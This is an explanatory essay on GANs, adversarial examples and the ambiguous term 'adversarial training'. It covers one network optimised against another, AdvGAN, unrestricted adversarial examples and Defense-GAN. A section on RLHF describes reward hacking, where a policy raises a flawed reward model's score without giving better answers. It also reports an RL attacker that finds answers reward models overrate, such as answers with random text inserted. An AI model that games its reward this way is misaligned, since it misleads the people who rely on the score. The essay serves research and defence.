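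Other people soon used "adversarial training" for GANs. In a July 2016 Quora session, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, was asked about recent breakthroughs in deep learning. He named "adversarial training (also called GAN for Generative Adversarial Networks)", according to KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016), and called GANs and their variations the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years. His endorsement was likely to spread the phrase.

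In December 2016 the main conference on neural networks had a workshop on adversarial training. The organisers, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and Radford, defined the term in *Adversarial Training* as a set of machines that learn together by pursuing competing goals, and gave GANs as the example. Their list of topics included "attack schemes based on adversarial perturbations", so the workshop also covered some adversarial machine learning. At a different workshop of the same conference, on reliable machine learning, Goodfellow (2016) gave a talk called *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. Because the title pairs the term with adversarial examples, he presumably used it to mean the defence against them.

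The following year, a paper about GANs by Apple researchers, with "Adversarial Training" in its title, won a best-paper award at a leading computer-vision conference. The researchers wanted to train a system to work out where a person is looking, but labelled photographs of eyes are expensive. They used simulated eyes instead, and trained a network against a discriminator to make the images look real without changing the direction of the gaze. The podcast company TWIML used this paper to explain the word "adversarial" in its newsletter *Oh so Adversarial, Part I*. It reserved "adversarial training" for GANs and "adversarial attacks" for the security subject, and warned that "adversarial machine learning" was ambiguous. Its use of "adversarial training" would mislead anyone who went on to read about defences against attacks, because one of those defences has the same name.

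University lecturers had come to use the phrase "adversarial training" for both subjects. Duvenaud's lecture *Adversarial Training*, at the University of Toronto, covered generative models and GANs. Arulraj's lecture of the same title (2019), at Georgia Tech, covered adversarial examples and defences. Both lecturers credit slides or a lecture by Goodfellow. A blog post on language processing, also titled *Adversarial Training* (Burst, 2019), applied the phrase to two separate methods, one that adds adversarial examples to the training data and one based on minimax optimisation.

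Both meanings of "adversarial training" are still in use. Researchers who study attacks nearly always mean the defence, while people who build image and video generators mean training against a discriminator. Lin and colleagues used "Adversarial Post-Training" in this second sense in the title of their 2025 paper on one-step video generation.

### A wide and a narrow "adversarial machine learning"

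Goodfellow also did a lot to popularise the wide sense of "adversarial machine learning". His fullest definition is in *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow*, an undated talk summary for the Association for Computing Machinery. Most learning algorithms, he explains, adjust one set of parameters to lower one cost function. In adversarial machine learning, two or more players compete, each adjusting its own parameters to lower its own cost function. The designer may contrive the conflict for a useful side effect, as in a GAN, or the conflict may be real, as between spammers and spam detectors.

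He had used the same scheme in September 2017 at a US Army Research Office workshop. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017) contrasted traditional machine learning, which looks for a minimum, with adversarial machine learning, which looks for an equilibrium. His examples were board games (Arthur Samuel's early checkers program and AlphaGo), GANs and spam detection. Almost all of the rest was about security and privacy, including poisoning, stolen models and adversarial examples. His invited talk *Adversarial Machine Learning*, given at a 2019 conference, was broader again. Its abstract describes a survey of adversarial techniques in several new research areas, from security and privacy to working with less labelled data.

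The wide sense has a purpose. In a checkers program, a GAN, and a contest between spammers and spam filters, improving one player changes the problem for another. Researchers who try to stop such players from cycling through the same strategies need one word that covers all the systems where this can happen.

Giving each player its own cost function also describes many real attacks better than a minimax problem does. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow gave the example of someone trying to get into a secure building by fooling a face-recognition system. This person has to be mistaken for somebody with access. The defender wants every identification to be correct, so if the system mistakes the attacker for a random stranger, the defender loses but the attacker gains nothing.

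Still, NIST has good reason to reserve the term for the security problem. A real opponent may do things the developer didn't foresee, so security researchers have to ask what the attacker knows and can change. Those questions matter little for a GAN, because the developer wrote both players and decides when each moves.

Some attacks also fit the wide definition badly. In membership inference, for example, an attacker tests whether a medical record was in a model's training set. The attacker may adjust a threshold, but the model has stopped learning and isn't competing with anyone. The definition is awkward for a field that mainly studies attacks, because it includes AlphaGo but doesn't easily cover membership inference.

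The security use of the word is also older. Goodfellow's timeline of adversarial examples in the 2017 slides starts with "Adversarial Classification", the 2004 paper on spam filters. He also didn't always keep to his wide definition. In the 2018 lecture, he said that one of the best things anyone could do for adversarial machine learning research was to find a practical way to measure performance in more realistic scenarios. He was talking about attacks on classifiers, and the remark makes little sense if the field includes board games.

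The narrow sense of "adversarial machine learning" seems better as the name of a field, while the wide sense is useful for describing a kind of mathematics. Readers can get confused when a text switches between the two without warning. Rigaki's *Adversarial Machine Learning with a focus on GANs* gives students both definitions on a single slide: "Learning in the face of adversaries" and "Two entities with their own cost functions". GANs fit the second definition, but they fit the first only if the discriminator counts as an adversary.

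### Confusion in teaching

Lecturers have practical reasons to cover GANs and adversarial examples together, since both need gradients with respect to an image and both involve fooling a classifier. Grosse's Toronto lecture, *Adversarial Learning*, covers both but keeps them distinct by defining each at the start. The title of Cevher's (2023) lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, joins the two terms with "and", which suggests that GANs are not part of adversarial machine learning.

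The spring 2026 lecture *Adversarial Inputs and Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gardos and Considine, 2026) goes further. It begins with Szegedy's invisible perturbations, then covers adversarial training as a defence and the work of Ilyas and colleagues on fragile patterns. After that it introduces GANs in one line: "use adversarial examples idea to build a really good image generator".

There is little evidence that GANs came from research on adversarial examples. Goodfellow told Bauman that the idea came from an argument about how to measure the quality of generated images, and the June 2014 paper doesn't present GANs as a use of adversarial examples. He had worked on Szegedy's paper the year before, so some influence is possible, but the documents don't show any.

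The summary is about half right as a description of how GANs work. Each generator update begins with the gradient that an attacker would use. But an attacker wants only the label to change, while a generator is supposed to change the picture itself until "real" is a reasonable label for it. Someone who took the summary literally might build a generator that produces noise which the discriminator classifies as a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar worry in 2014. The summary probably does the students little harm, since the slides that follow describe GAN training correctly.

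A student who has to rely on a forum may get a worse answer. In *Difference between Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and Adversarial Neural Networks*, an undated thread on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, a student working in French asks about two kinds of model for a school project: GANs and "Réseaux de Neurones Adverses", which the student translates, with some doubt, as "adversarial neural networks". The student can't find any difference between them. The first reply is that GANs are a subset of adversarial neural networks.

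That answer is defensible if "adversarial" is used in its broad sense, but it didn't help much, because the student then asked whether adversarial networks are the same as adversarial training. A later reply drew the distinction the student probably needed. It described a GAN as a network that generates outputs with the help of an opposing network, and suggested that the other term refers to protecting networks against outside threats. This reply got two likes, compared with four for the first.

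Even writers who notice the difference can understate it. An article from Security Intelligence, a cybersecurity publication, explains adversarial examples and then says that GANs use "a slightly different definition" of "adversarial". GANs, unlike adversarial examples, involve no attacker.

### Working out which sense a text intends

In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow advised researchers to define the game they are studying, including what each side can do, what each side is trying to minimize, and who moves first. A reader can ask similar questions about an ambiguous text, such as who the opponent is, what it is allowed to change, and which model the developer keeps.

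Readers can usually tell which subject a text is about by looking at who or what the opponent is. If it is a network that the developer trains and controls, the text is about a GAN or something like it. If it is a person or organisation outside the developer's control, or an algorithm standing in for one, the text is about security. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself also has an opponent that the developer controls, so it is adversarial only in the wide sense.

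If the text is vague about the opponent, what it may change can help. A discriminator changes only its own weights, and so the scores it gives. An attacker may change an input or some of the training data, and a careful author will state a limit, such as a budget of 8/255 per pixel. (Attackers who are after private information may change nothing.)

The model a developer keeps is a weaker clue. Developers normally keep the generator after GAN training, and they keep the classifier after defensive adversarial training. But LeCun was excited about GANs in 2016 partly because developers could keep the discriminator and use the features it learns to help build another classifier. A developer who does this ends up with a classifier that has trained against an opponent, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a defended one.

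The Apple paper shows why it helps to ask all three questions. The "Adversarial Training" in its title refers to a GAN, though it sounds like a defence because the paper's purpose is to improve a gaze detector. The opponent is a discriminator that the researchers built themselves, and it can change only its own weights. After training, the researchers keep the network that makes simulated eyes look real and use its images to train the detector. Nobody in the paper is trying to fool the finished detector.

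## What happens when one network is optimised to satisfy another

Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished GANs from adversarial examples in 2014, but their proofs don't settle why a generator learns to make faces instead of noise that the discriminator scores as highly as a face. The generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient, and the discriminator is a classifier, so meaningless patterns might fool it as they can fool other classifiers.

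The same puzzle arises with any scoring network, meaning a trained network whose output another process is designed to raise or lower. Examples include a discriminator and the reward model that scores a chatbot's answers during training. What happens depends largely on whether the scoring network stays fixed or keeps learning.

### Why generators don't settle for noise

The usual answer is that the discriminator keeps learning. If the generator finds a noise pattern that scores well, the discriminator trains on that pattern as a generated image at the next update, and the pattern's score drops. An ideal discriminator would reject it immediately, because the formula for D* gives zero for anything that never occurs in the real data.

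When the scoring network never changes, images of noise can be optimised to score better than a GAN's pictures. FID uses a fixed classifier, Inception, to measure how close generated images are to real ones, and a lower score means they are closer. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) optimised images of noise to lower their FID and reached 1.05 on ImageNet, while the GAN that Hyun and colleagues trained from scratch scored 1.56.

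Retraining the discriminator can't be the whole explanation. It removes each trick only after the generator has used it, so the generator could keep switching to new kinds of noise. GANs do sometimes behave like this, as in the toy experiment where the generator cycled through clusters of data as the discriminator learned to reject each one. Something else must either limit the number of tricks or make real-looking images easier to reach than noise.

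The generator's architecture may rule noise out. A generator can't produce every possible combination of pixel values, and most image generators build a picture from coarse shapes to fine detail, which might make a precise pattern of pixel noise hard to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues did say that a generator covers only a "limited family" of distributions, but they were explaining why their proofs don't apply in practice, and they didn't test whether the family excludes noise. There is also some evidence against the idea, because the attacking network in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* learned to produce perturbations that fool a classifier. Neural networks can evidently generate this kind of pattern when their training rewards it.

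Gradient penalties are a better-supported candidate. A tiny change to an image can raise its score a lot only if the score is steep in that direction. If the slope never exceeds 1, a change of length 0.5 can't move the score by more than 0.5. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues noticed in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (2017) that when a GAN got stuck on a narrow range of outputs, the discriminator often had sharp gradients around some of the real data. Penalising those gradients led to fewer collapses. But the first GAN had no such penalty and still produced recognisable digits, so penalties can't be necessary in every case. Most of the evidence for them is also about whether training settles down, which is slightly different from whether it produces noise.

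### A GAN with one weight on each side

In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied that question with a minimal GAN. Every real data point is 0. The generator always outputs a single number, t, so it is perfect when t = 0. The discriminator gives any number x the score s·x, where s is its only weight, and a high score means "generated".

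With the simplest loss, the value of the game is s·t, which the generator lowers by changing t and the discriminator raises by changing s. This is the product game from the comparison of the two minimax problems, with t and s in place of u and v. With a step size of 0.1, each update subtracts 0.1s from t and adds 0.1t to s.

Suppose both start at 1 and the developer freezes the discriminator. Then t falls by 0.1 at every step. It reaches the data after ten steps, but the score keeps improving in the same direction, so t reaches −9 after a hundred. With the logarithmic loss of the original GAN, it would reach about −6. A fixed discriminator moves the generator towards the data at first, but does not stop it there.

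If both weights update at the same time, t passes the data after about eight steps. By then, the discriminator's updates have moved its slope s in the same direction for so long that it is at its steepest, 1.47. The generator overshoots, s slowly changes sign, and the same thing happens from the other side.

A gradient penalty adds γs²/2 to the discriminator's loss, which pulls s towards zero at every step. The last row of the table uses γ = 1.

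| What the developer updates | t after 10 steps | t after 100 steps | s after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator only | 0.00 | −9.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | −0.31 | −0.56 | −2.26 |
| Both, with the penalty | 0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The second row looks tolerable at step 100 only because of where the generator is in its cycle around the solution. The distance from the solution, measured across both weights, has grown from 1.41 to 2.33. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with simultaneous updates this distance grows at every step, however small the step size.

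This happens because nothing in the game rewards the discriminator for being flat at the real data, and the penalty adds that incentive. Mescheder and colleagues proved that, with the penalty, training converges from any starting point near the solution if the steps are small enough. *Local Stability and Performance of Simple Gradient Penalty mu-Wasserstein GAN* (2018) states that, for this tiny GAN, it converges from any starting point.

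Not every restriction on the slope works. In a Wasserstein GAN with slopes limited to 1, the best discriminator's slope has to jump between −1 and 1 whenever t changes sign, and a fixed number of small updates can't make that jump. Mescheder and colleagues found that the usual Wasserstein gradient penalty, whose target slope is 1, also fails here, as does the penalty Kodali and colleagues proposed. Adding random noise to the data does work.

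It is less certain how far this carries over to photographs. Realistic images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible pixel values, and Mescheder and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from the directions that lead out of the slice. Nothing rewards the discriminator for having a slope of zero in those directions either. Perturbations that fool classifiers also tend to lead out of the slice, so a penalty that flattens the discriminator in these directions should make it harder for a generator to gain by adding noise. That last step is an inference that the image experiments did not test. They found that training on ImageNet and on high-resolution faces quickly led to mode collapse without a penalty but was stable with the R1 penalty.

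### Pictures from a fixed classifier

In all these examples a fixed scoring network gives a bad result, which suggests that the other process will exploit the network unless it is continually retrained. An important exception is a fixed classifier that has had adversarial training, because an attack on it can produce a picture.

The effect was first seen by accident of a sort, when Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues attacked robust classifiers and found that the altered images had taken on visible features of the wrong class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into a way of generating images. They trained an ordinary design of classifier, a ResNet-50, against small perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, and then left its weights alone. To make a picture of a given class, they

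1. fitted a bell curve to the pixel values of the training images in that class;
2. drew a random starting image from it, which is a coloured blur;
3. ran a targeted PGD attack that changes the blur, within a budget, so that the classifier gives the chosen class a higher probability.

With the robust classifier, this procedure produces a recognisable animal or object, whereas with a normal one it would produce something close to the original blur with a confident label. It uses no generator or discriminator, and is the same procedure an attacker would use.

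Robust training makes the difference because it removes the easy ways of changing the label. If no invisible change can turn a blur into a "dog", an attack has to make visible changes, and the most effective ones are apparently things like fur and ears. Researchers disagree on the details. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two competing accounts, one in which adversarial training makes a classifier learn more high-level features and one in which it keeps the gradients close to the set of realistic images. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model* (2022) offers a third, in which adversarial training is already a form of generative training. These accounts may well be compatible.

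The same classifier could also fill in missing parts of a picture, turn horses into zebras, and make rough sketches look like photographs. It could enlarge small images too, but by the standard pixel-by-pixel measure the results were only slightly better than simple interpolation (21.53 decibels against 21.30). An attack on a robust classifier can only bring out the features that the classifier uses. When Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras using a classifier trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the attack changed the background instead of adding stripes, because the classifier relied partly on the background.

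Santurkar and colleagues reported the Inception Score, which, like FID, comes from the Inception classifier. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, their images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, the leading GAN of the time. Real photographs scored 331.9. By FID, though, their images were much worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4. They explain the mismatch by calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples". Because attacks often transfer, an image optimised to get a confident label from one network will tend to get one from Inception as well. FID compares whole collections of images and is harder to improve in this way, though a direct attack can do it, as the noise images with an FID of 1.05 show.

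*On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* also tested a robust replacement for FID, which used a version of Inception trained on adversarial examples. Noise images optimised against this version in the same way scored 340 instead of 1.05, so the attack largely failed. Larger pixel perturbations could still distort the robust score considerably, but only about a tenth as much as a small perturbation distorted ordinary FID.

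A robust classifier can therefore stay fixed while images are optimised heavily to satisfy it, but the resulting images are much worse than a good generator's. The classifier was trained to tell a dog from a cat, which doesn't require learning everything that makes an image look like a photograph. Some researchers have instead used a robust classifier to guide a separate generator. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that a diffusion model makes better images when it follows the gradients of a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one.

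### One network that classifies and generates

Another approach is to teach the classifier what real images look like. In 2019 Will Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary classifier already has room for this information. It gives an image one raw score for each class, f₁ to f_K, and turns them into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores. With two classes, the scores (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first class a probability of 0.88. So the overall level of the scores is free to mean something else. Grathwohl and colleagues used it to define an energy:

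E(x) = −log(e^f₁ + … + e^f_K)

The energy is about −2.1 for the first pair of scores and −12.1 for the second. Training the classifier to give real images low energy and other images high energy produces a joint energy-based model (JEM). A JEM can label images, and it can also make them by starting from noise and moving step by step towards lower energy.

Training was slow and unstable because every update needed new images generated by the model. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that the original method used about 20 sampling steps per update. The method was also much less robust than people had thought. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) measured only 6.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised this to 30.55% but lowered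 accuracy on normal images from 92.9% to 85.2%.

Recent versions rely more heavily on adversarial training. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the energies of normal, attacked and generated images across several kinds of model. An attack changed an image's energy by an average of 10.18 in a normally trained classifier, 5.93 in a JEM and 1.46 in a classifier with standard adversarial training. But the JEM gave generated images energies much closer to those of real ones. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a model which gave all three kinds of image similar energies might classify images, resist attacks and generate new images. To build one, they added a minimax problem in which an attack raises an image's energy as far as possible and training then lowers it.

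Their best model classifies 90.39% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly and 66.30% of images attacked with AutoAttack, with an FID of 27.42. Training took about 67 hours on one consumer graphics card. They estimate that a rival method, which trains on a million images from a diffusion model, would take about 1,438 hours, and it reaches 63.35% on attacked images.

These robustness figures deserve some caution. Jiang and colleagues used standard AutoAttack, without designing an attack for their own method. One of their control runs is also puzzling. For a slightly weaker version of the model, they switched off everything except the part that corresponds to ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy under attack fell only from 64.61% to 62.96%, while the adversarially trained models they compare themselves with score between 50% and 56%. Most of their lead must therefore come from something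 other than the new minimax problem. What the control run did lose was the ability to generate, with its FID rising from 39.67 to 173.53. (That run also broke down partway through training, which may account for some of the rise.)

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, came closer to combining the two subjects of this comparison in a single network. They start from a classifier that already has adversarial training and continue as follows:

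1. Take a batch of training images and a batch of unrelated photographs.
2. Run a PGD attack of T steps on the unrelated photographs, lowering their energy so that the network rates them as more like the training data.
3. Update the network to tell the attacked photographs from the real training images, using the same loss as a GAN's discriminator.
4. Attack the training images too, within a small budget, and update the network to give them their correct labels.

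Steps 2 and 3 are a GAN in which an attack on the current weights, rather than a generator, produces the fake images. After each update to the weights, the next attack targets a slightly different network. Step 4 is ordinary adversarial training, which also serves as a gradient penalty. An earlier version of the method needed the R1 penalty to remain stable, but Yin and colleagues found that step 4 kept the gradients at real images under control without it. When they replaced step 4 with normal training, the gradients exploded. This is probably the clearest evidence that robustness to small changes and stable training against a discriminator are related problems.

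The table gives results on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. The attack is AutoAttack with a Euclidean budget of 3.0, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network and training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ResNet-50, joint training, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ResNet-50, joint training, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
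| ConvNeXt-Large, joint training, T = 110 | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

The three ResNet-50 rows are the best comparison, because the networks have the same design and the same kind of robustness. As image quality improves, accuracy falls, and beyond some point robustness falls too. The trade-off is sharper on CIFAR-100, where accuracy falls from 72.16% to 60.12% at the best image quality. The method takes modestly more computing than adversarial training alone, between 1.05 and 1.56 times as much.

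The FID of 3.29 is very good for a classifier, and slightly better than those of some well-known diffusion models. The achievement isn't quite the same, though, because the best version starts from a photograph of something else and changes it, while a diffusion model starts from pure noise. The classifier can start from noise too, but the pictures are worse. Yin and colleagues also show that, at its best, the network gives every realistic image an energy of zero, which corresponds to a probability of ½ of being real. So it can learn which images are plausible, but not how common each kind is.

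A model like this can help explain its own classifications. Someone who wants to know why it labelled a picture "cat" can look for the smallest change that would make it label the picture "dog". With an ordinary classifier, that change is invisible noise, which explains nothing. Yin and colleagues compared their network on CIFAR-10 with an earlier robust classifier, at settings where both gave the altered images about 89% confidence. The images altered using their network looked more like real members of the new class, with an average FID of 25.53 against 43.18 for the older network (lower is better). Their network is worse than the older one at recognising images that belong to none of its classes, and it tends to be overconfident on ImageNet.

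### Reward models and the language models trained on them

Developers of chatbots also train one network to satisfy another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, R, learns from these choices to score any answer. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly.

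The reward model's loss on a pair is

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the function that turned the toy spam filter's score into a probability. If the preferred answer scores one point more, the loss is 0.31. The relativistic GAN loss compares two scores in a similar way, with a real image in place of the preferred answer and a generated one in place of the rejected answer.

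During RLHF the reward model normally stays fixed, so the policy is in the same position as the generator in the one-weight GAN with s frozen at 1. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As a policy trained against one of the smaller models, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Similarly, t in the one-weight GAN moved towards the data for ten steps and then away from it while its score kept improving. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score through flaws in the reward model rather than through better answers.

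The usual protection is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting model. The developer subtracts β times the KL divergence between the two from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. This works a little like a perturbation budget, except that it sets no fixed limit, so the policy can still move far from the starting model if the reward is high enough.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the reward model itself. They first had to find its mistakes. Methods that work on images don't transfer well to text, which has no pixels to adjust slightly, and methods that swap words for synonyms rarely found serious errors. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write bad responses that the reward model scores highly.

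Nobody has a formula for a bad answer, so they used disagreement between two reward models. R₁ is the target and R₂ is another reward model. The attacking policy gets a reward of

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ rates the answer higher than the average answer from the original language model. If R₁ is lower than that, the policy gets a much smaller reward. With λ = 2, an answer that scores 1.5 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ earns 5.5, while an answer that both models rate at 1.5 earns −1.5. The attack therefore looks for answers that only the target overrates.

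Bukharin and colleagues tested attacks on a target reward model, using a gold reward model as the judge. They counted an attack as a strict success if the answer scored above average on the target but in roughly the worst few percent on the gold model. Their method succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while synonym swaps never succeeded. A policy trained against the target for three times too long succeeded 1.34% of the time, which suggests that ordinary RLHF goes wrong more gradually than a deliberate attack.

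They also attacked three leading reward models of the time and succeeded in more than 80% of attempts, as judged by people and large language models. The largest target had 340 billion weights, while the attacking policy started from a model with 8 billion. The reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of these bad answers with good answers from the original language model and marked the bad ones as rejected. They trained a new reward model from scratch on the old data plus the new pairs, then attacked that model too. They stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer worked. With the resulting reward models, RLHF could run for three times as many steps as usual without reward hacking.

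The method needs no further human labels, but each round requires training the attacker with reinforcement learning and completely retraining the reward model. The attack also needs a second reward model throughout. The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that the reward model resists that attack, much as a classifier trained on FGSM examples resists FGSM. The longer RLHF runs are better evidence, since an ordinary policy isn't limited to the attacker's methods. Even so, lasting three times as many steps doesn't rule out failure later.

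A reward model repaired in this way is closer to Santurkar's robust classifier than to a discriminator, because the developer strengthens it beforehand and then freezes it while the policy trains. Discriminator-based distillation, which researchers applied to large language models in late 2025, resembles a GAN more closely. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate the answers of a larger teacher model. In this version, a discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and its score serves as the student's reward. The student and discriminator both keep training, so a trick that earns the student a high score should soon stop working. The method requires training a second network alongside the first, with the usual difficulty of keeping the two in balance.

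### Limits of the comparison with GANs

The biggest obstacle to retraining a reward model like a discriminator is getting the labels. A discriminator's labels are automatic because each sample is known to be real or generated, so it can learn from each new kind of output the generator produces. In RLHF, an answer isn't bad just because the policy produced it. It may be better than anything in the training data, which is what the developer hopes for. Someone or something has to judge it, and human judges are slow and expensive.

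Bukharin and colleagues avoid this by labelling only the extreme cases. Among ordinary answers in their test, disagreement between the two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold model's quality scores (−0.05). Among the answers their attack produced, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement was a fairly good sign of a bad answer. The method works for answers with random text in the middle, but it is unlikely to catch a mistake that both reward models share, such as high scores for confident but wrong answers, because they wouldn't disagree.

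GANs and RLHF also have different goals. A GAN has succeeded when its discriminator does no better than chance at telling generated samples from real ones, but a reward model that did no better than chance would be useless because it would give the policy no signal to learn from. Distillation is an exception because the student is meant to match the teacher, so a discriminator suits it better than it suits RLHF in general.

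A GAN's generator learns from gradients passed back through its output, which doesn't work directly for text because a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this limit in 2014, writing that GANs "cannot model discrete data". Language model developers get round it with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished answer. The model being trained, called the policy, therefore gets one number per answer, while an image generator gets a gradient for every pixel. This makes learning less efficient. It also means that hiding or flattening the scorer's gradient, which can at least slow down an attack on an image classifier, offers no protection against a policy that never uses it.

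## Generators used to attack, defend and mislead other networks

In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to fool a discriminator that the developer built for the purpose. The same methods work against somebody else's classifier, and several groups have trained generators, or searched their outputs, to fool one. Others have put a generator in front of a classifier to protect it.

### A generator that outputs perturbations

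FGSM and PGD start again from nothing for every image. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a network once to produce perturbations for any image. Their system, AdvGAN, has three parts. The generator takes an image x and outputs a change, G(x). The discriminator tries to tell altered images, x + G(x), from unaltered ones. The third part is the classifier under attack, whose weights stay fixed. The generator minimises

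L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge

In AdvGAN, L_adv is low when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and L_GAN is low when the altered image passes the discriminator. L_hinge is zero until the change to the image exceeds a chosen length, and then it grows. AdvGAN belongs to both fields because it has a GAN's two networks and an attack's limit on the size of the change.

Once the generator is trained, the attacker no longer needs the classifier. Excluding training time, AdvGAN makes 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for a search method. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, AdvGAN succeeded against an undefended classifier 98.3% of the time with its discriminator and 91.1% of the time without it. This difference is a little surprising, because the discriminator rewards realism, not misclassification.

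An attacker who can only query a classifier can train a copy on its outputs and attack the copy. When Xiao and colleagues trained the copy once and froze it, only 10.3% of the generator's images fooled the original, a CIFAR-10 network. When they kept updating the copy with the original's outputs on the generator's latest images, the rate rose to 78.5%. The generator had probably learned to exploit flaws that only the frozen copy had, and updating the copy removed them.

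AdvGAN fooled adversarially trained classifiers much less often, with success rates between 5.6% and 29.5%. It still beat FGSM and the slower search in 14 of 15 comparisons. But Xiao and colleagues made these examples against undefended networks, as an attacker unaware of the defence would, so the low rates are weak evidence that robust networks can withstand a trained generator. When the attacker knew the defence, PGD caused Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to misclassify more than half the images.

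The AdvGAN paper's abstract reports first place in a public contest to attack a robust MNIST network "with 92.76% accuracy". This is the accuracy the network kept under a black-box attack, though it is easy to misread as the attack's success rate. The attack fooled the network about 7% of the time. With full access to the network, AdvGAN lowered its accuracy to 88.93%, only slightly below the 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD with many restarts.

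### Misclassified images made from scratch

An attacker can create a new image instead of altering an existing one. For example, someone who wants to fool a car's vision system could put stickers on a stop sign or manufacture a new sign with a slightly different size and font. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people label one way and the classifier another. A perturbation budget can't rule out such images because there is no original to measure the change from.

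Song and colleagues used a GAN whose generator takes a class as well as random noise, so it can be asked for a particular digit, such as a 3. They kept its weights fixed and searched for noise that produced an image of the requested class that the target classifier got wrong. A second classifier, trained with the GAN, helped keep the image in its intended class. The gradient passes through the image as in GAN training, but it is used to change the noise instead of the weights. They explain the attack's success by the linear arithmetic described earlier, in which small changes to many noise values add up if the score is roughly linear in the noise.

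These images had no existing labels, so Song and colleagues paid five people to label each one and took the majority answer. They tested the attack against two certified defences on MNIST. The first guarantees that perturbations of up to 0.1 can fool it on at most 35.0% of digits, and the second guarantees at most 5.8%. The attack succeeded 86.6% of the time against the first and 88.8% against the second.

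The search kept only images that the classifier had got wrong, so 88.8% is the share of these images that people agreed showed the intended digit, not the classifier's error rate on generated digits in general. Song and colleagues point out that the attack didn't disprove either certificate, because the certificates cover only small changes to existing images.

Song and colleagues had to raise the perturbation budget to 0.31 for one certified classifier and 0.2 for the other to fool them about as often as the generated digits did. People could tell these perturbed digits from real ones 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. The generated digits were more convincing, but people could still tell them from real ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

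The attack also worked on adversarially trained networks, with success rates of 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on classifying faces as male or female. The MNIST images were fairly specific to their target. When Song and colleagues gave the ones that people had confirmed to a network of the same design without adversarial training, it labelled 95.1% correctly. Most of the images were therefore not especially strange digits, and the adversarially trained network made mistakes of its own that testing with small perturbations had not revealed.

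Goodfellow, Carlini and others independently used the same name that year for a contest on adversarial examples beyond small perturbations.

### Defense-GAN

If a generator can make only realistic images, it might also be able to remove an attacker's perturbation. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and then classify an input x in two steps:

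1. Search for the noise z that makes ‖G(z) − x‖² as small as possible, typically with 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting points.
2. Give the classifier G(z) instead of x.

Suppose a generator can make only two-pixel images in which both pixels are equal. If an attacker changes (0.6, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.5), the defender can remove the perturbation by replacing the altered image with the nearest one the generator can make, which is (0.6, 0.6). The defender doesn't need to know how the attacker chose the perturbation or retrain the classifier.

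Samangouei and colleagues tested four MNIST classifiers against three white-box attacks. The attacks reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy to between 1.7% and 33.1%, and Defense-GAN raised it to between 91.6% and 98.9%. Against black-box FGSM attacks, Defense-GAN kept accuracy between 88% and 94%. It did worse on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures, where accuracy under black-box attack fell as low as 37%. The attacks altered many of these pictures enough that people also found them hard to recognise.

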